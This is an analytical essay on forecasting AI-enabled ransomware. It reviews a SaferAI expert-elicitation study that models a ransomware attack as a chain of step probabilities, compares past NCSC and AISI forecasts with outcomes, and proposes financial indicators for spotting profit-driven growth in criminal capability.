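A more detailed way to forecast is to ask experts about each part of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for the AI safety organisation SaferAI and its partners in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected yearly harm by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

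Of the 43 security experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They considered only one of the nine attacks, in which a group of about ten people with $1 million in resources used ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, hoping for ransoms of around $100,000. For each factor, the experts estimated the most likely figure and a range around it, and said how sure they were that the range contained the right answer. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates. A language model playing five invented experts supplied estimates for all nine attacks.

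In the model for this attack, every step must succeed. Before AI, the chances were 60% for getting in, 50% for running the malware, 70% for gaining greater control, 65% for spreading through the network, 80% for doing the damage and about 30% for getting paid. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 3.3%. If AI made the five technical steps certain, the overall chance would rise to 30%, about nine times as high, even though victims were no more willing to pay. If AI instead raised only the chance of payment, from 30% to 45%, the overall chance would rise to 4.9%.

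The chance that a ransomware attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Technical help could therefore increase ransomware revenue a great deal, even if victims respond as they do now. But a firm that halves the attacker's chance of getting in also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however good the attacker is at the other steps.

The study's five simulated experts reached a "strong consensus" that ransom sizes depend more on victims than on attackers' skill. They argued that a firm's revenue limits what it can pay, that its backups and insurance affect whether it pays, and that established groups already know how to set a price. They also doubted that hacking skill would carry over to negotiation. Five versions of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

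Some of the human experts pointed out that groups already match demands to a company's size and that asking for too much might put it out of business. Others thought AI could find more valuable data or make nastier threats, such as to harm a hospital's patients. Actual payments give the first view some support, since claimed attacks have risen much faster than ransomware revenue.

The experts also disagreed about how many new attackers AI would bring in. Some thought the main barrier for newcomers was joining an established ransomware group, citing the one-bitcoin deposit LockBit had asked of new affiliates. LockBit's entry fee is now far lower, which weakens that argument.

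In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm, and AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks increased it further. No single factor explained most of the rise. For the ransomware attack, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

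The study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI without safeguards and that defenders do not improve their protection in response. In terms of the lag formula, *Lc* is zero and defenders gain nothing from new models. Both assumptions raise the study's estimates. The study also does not model a reinvestment loop. It bases the number of attackers and attempts on what AI can do, not on what criminals earned the year before, so it forecasts only the growth that comes from AI capability developed outside the criminal groups.

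### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would increase the volume and impact of ransomware. According to TRM Labs, the agency reasoned that AI would give less-skilled criminals abilities that used to require a team.

The forecast about volume was right, at least from 2025, when claimed attacks and the number of active groups both rose sharply. But takedowns had already scattered two of the largest groups, and novices got little help from AI coding tools, so the forecast may have come true mostly for other reasons.

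Impact is harder to judge because it can mean several things. Ransom payments did not rise, but victims' losses can grow anyway. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all ransomware groups received that year. One extreme case doesn't establish a trend, and the article gives no sign that AI made the attack worse.

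The NCSC has since made a similar forecast for the period to 2027. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it almost certain that AI will make intrusions more effective and threats more frequent and intense. The forecast gives no figures, so almost any rise in attacks would appear to confirm it. A forecast that attacks would double by the end of 2027 while average payments stayed above a stated amount would be easier to test and more useful to a company planning its defences.

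Estimates of AI capability have erred in the other direction. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months, but within months the institute's own cyber tests showed a much faster rate. AISI did not offer its trend as a prediction, but anyone who used it as one would have underestimated progress. Together, the two cases suggest that forecasters should expect better models than the trend implies and a slower effect on criminal income. The expectation about income rests on a single forecast, and there is at least one counterexample. North Korea's launderers cashed out the Bybit money far faster than TRM's Ari Redbord had thought they could.

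The newest official warning is too recent to test. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action in June. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities out of criminals' hands. If they are right, a prudent defender should plan for a short *Lc* even if most criminals are still slow to adopt AI.

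### Signs of growth from profit

If profit drives growth in capability, rich groups should improve faster than poor ones that can use the same models. If AI developed outside the groups drives it, groups should improve at about the same time, soon after better models become available. The thresholds below are judgements, set high enough that ordinary variation is unlikely to reach them.

| Indicator | Recent level | Threshold |
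|---|---|---|
| Ransomware revenue per active group | Down about 17% in 2025 | Up at least 10% a year for two years |
| Useful AI spending per attack | About $85 for a long simulated attack | More than $4,800, with richer groups getting better results |
| Payments to access brokers | About $14 million a year | More than $21 million, with ransom payments rising at least as fast |

The fall in revenue per group is calculated from Chainalysis's first estimates for 2024 and 2025 and TRM's 21% rise in the number of groups. The average could also rise because weak groups closed, so tracking the revenue of groups such as Akira in the year after a very profitable one would be more useful. That would still leave out other income. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told The Record that some ransomware developers can make money from subscriptions even if victims don't pay.

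AI now costs too little for rich groups to gain much advantage by spending more on it. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading commercial model, or 0.2% of the roughly $47,600 an affiliate keeps from a median ransom. But AISI found that results would probably keep improving with larger budgets, especially with recent models. If the most effective attacks required thousands of dollars of AI use, a group with savings could attempt many attacks that a poor one could not afford. The threshold of $4,800 is about a tenth of the affiliate's share. Investigators would need leaked accounts or AI developers' records to see such spending.

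Reported losses to AI-assisted scams are a poor substitute for data on spending. TRM found that such losses rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but from a very small base and largely because of one report.

Payments to access brokers could provide an earlier warning. An affiliate has to buy access before using it, and Chainalysis says these payments come about 30 days before ransom payments. A sudden rise could therefore mean more attacks on companies the following month. The rise alone would not show a reinvestment loop, because the buyers' money may have come from anywhere.

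A better test would check whether ransoms and payments to brokers each increase the other. After a group receives a large ransom, its payments to brokers should rise and stay higher than those of similar groups that received no large ransom, and its own ransoms should then rise too. Blockchain analysts could check this with the dates they already have, but they would have to allow for the fall in the price and quality of access.
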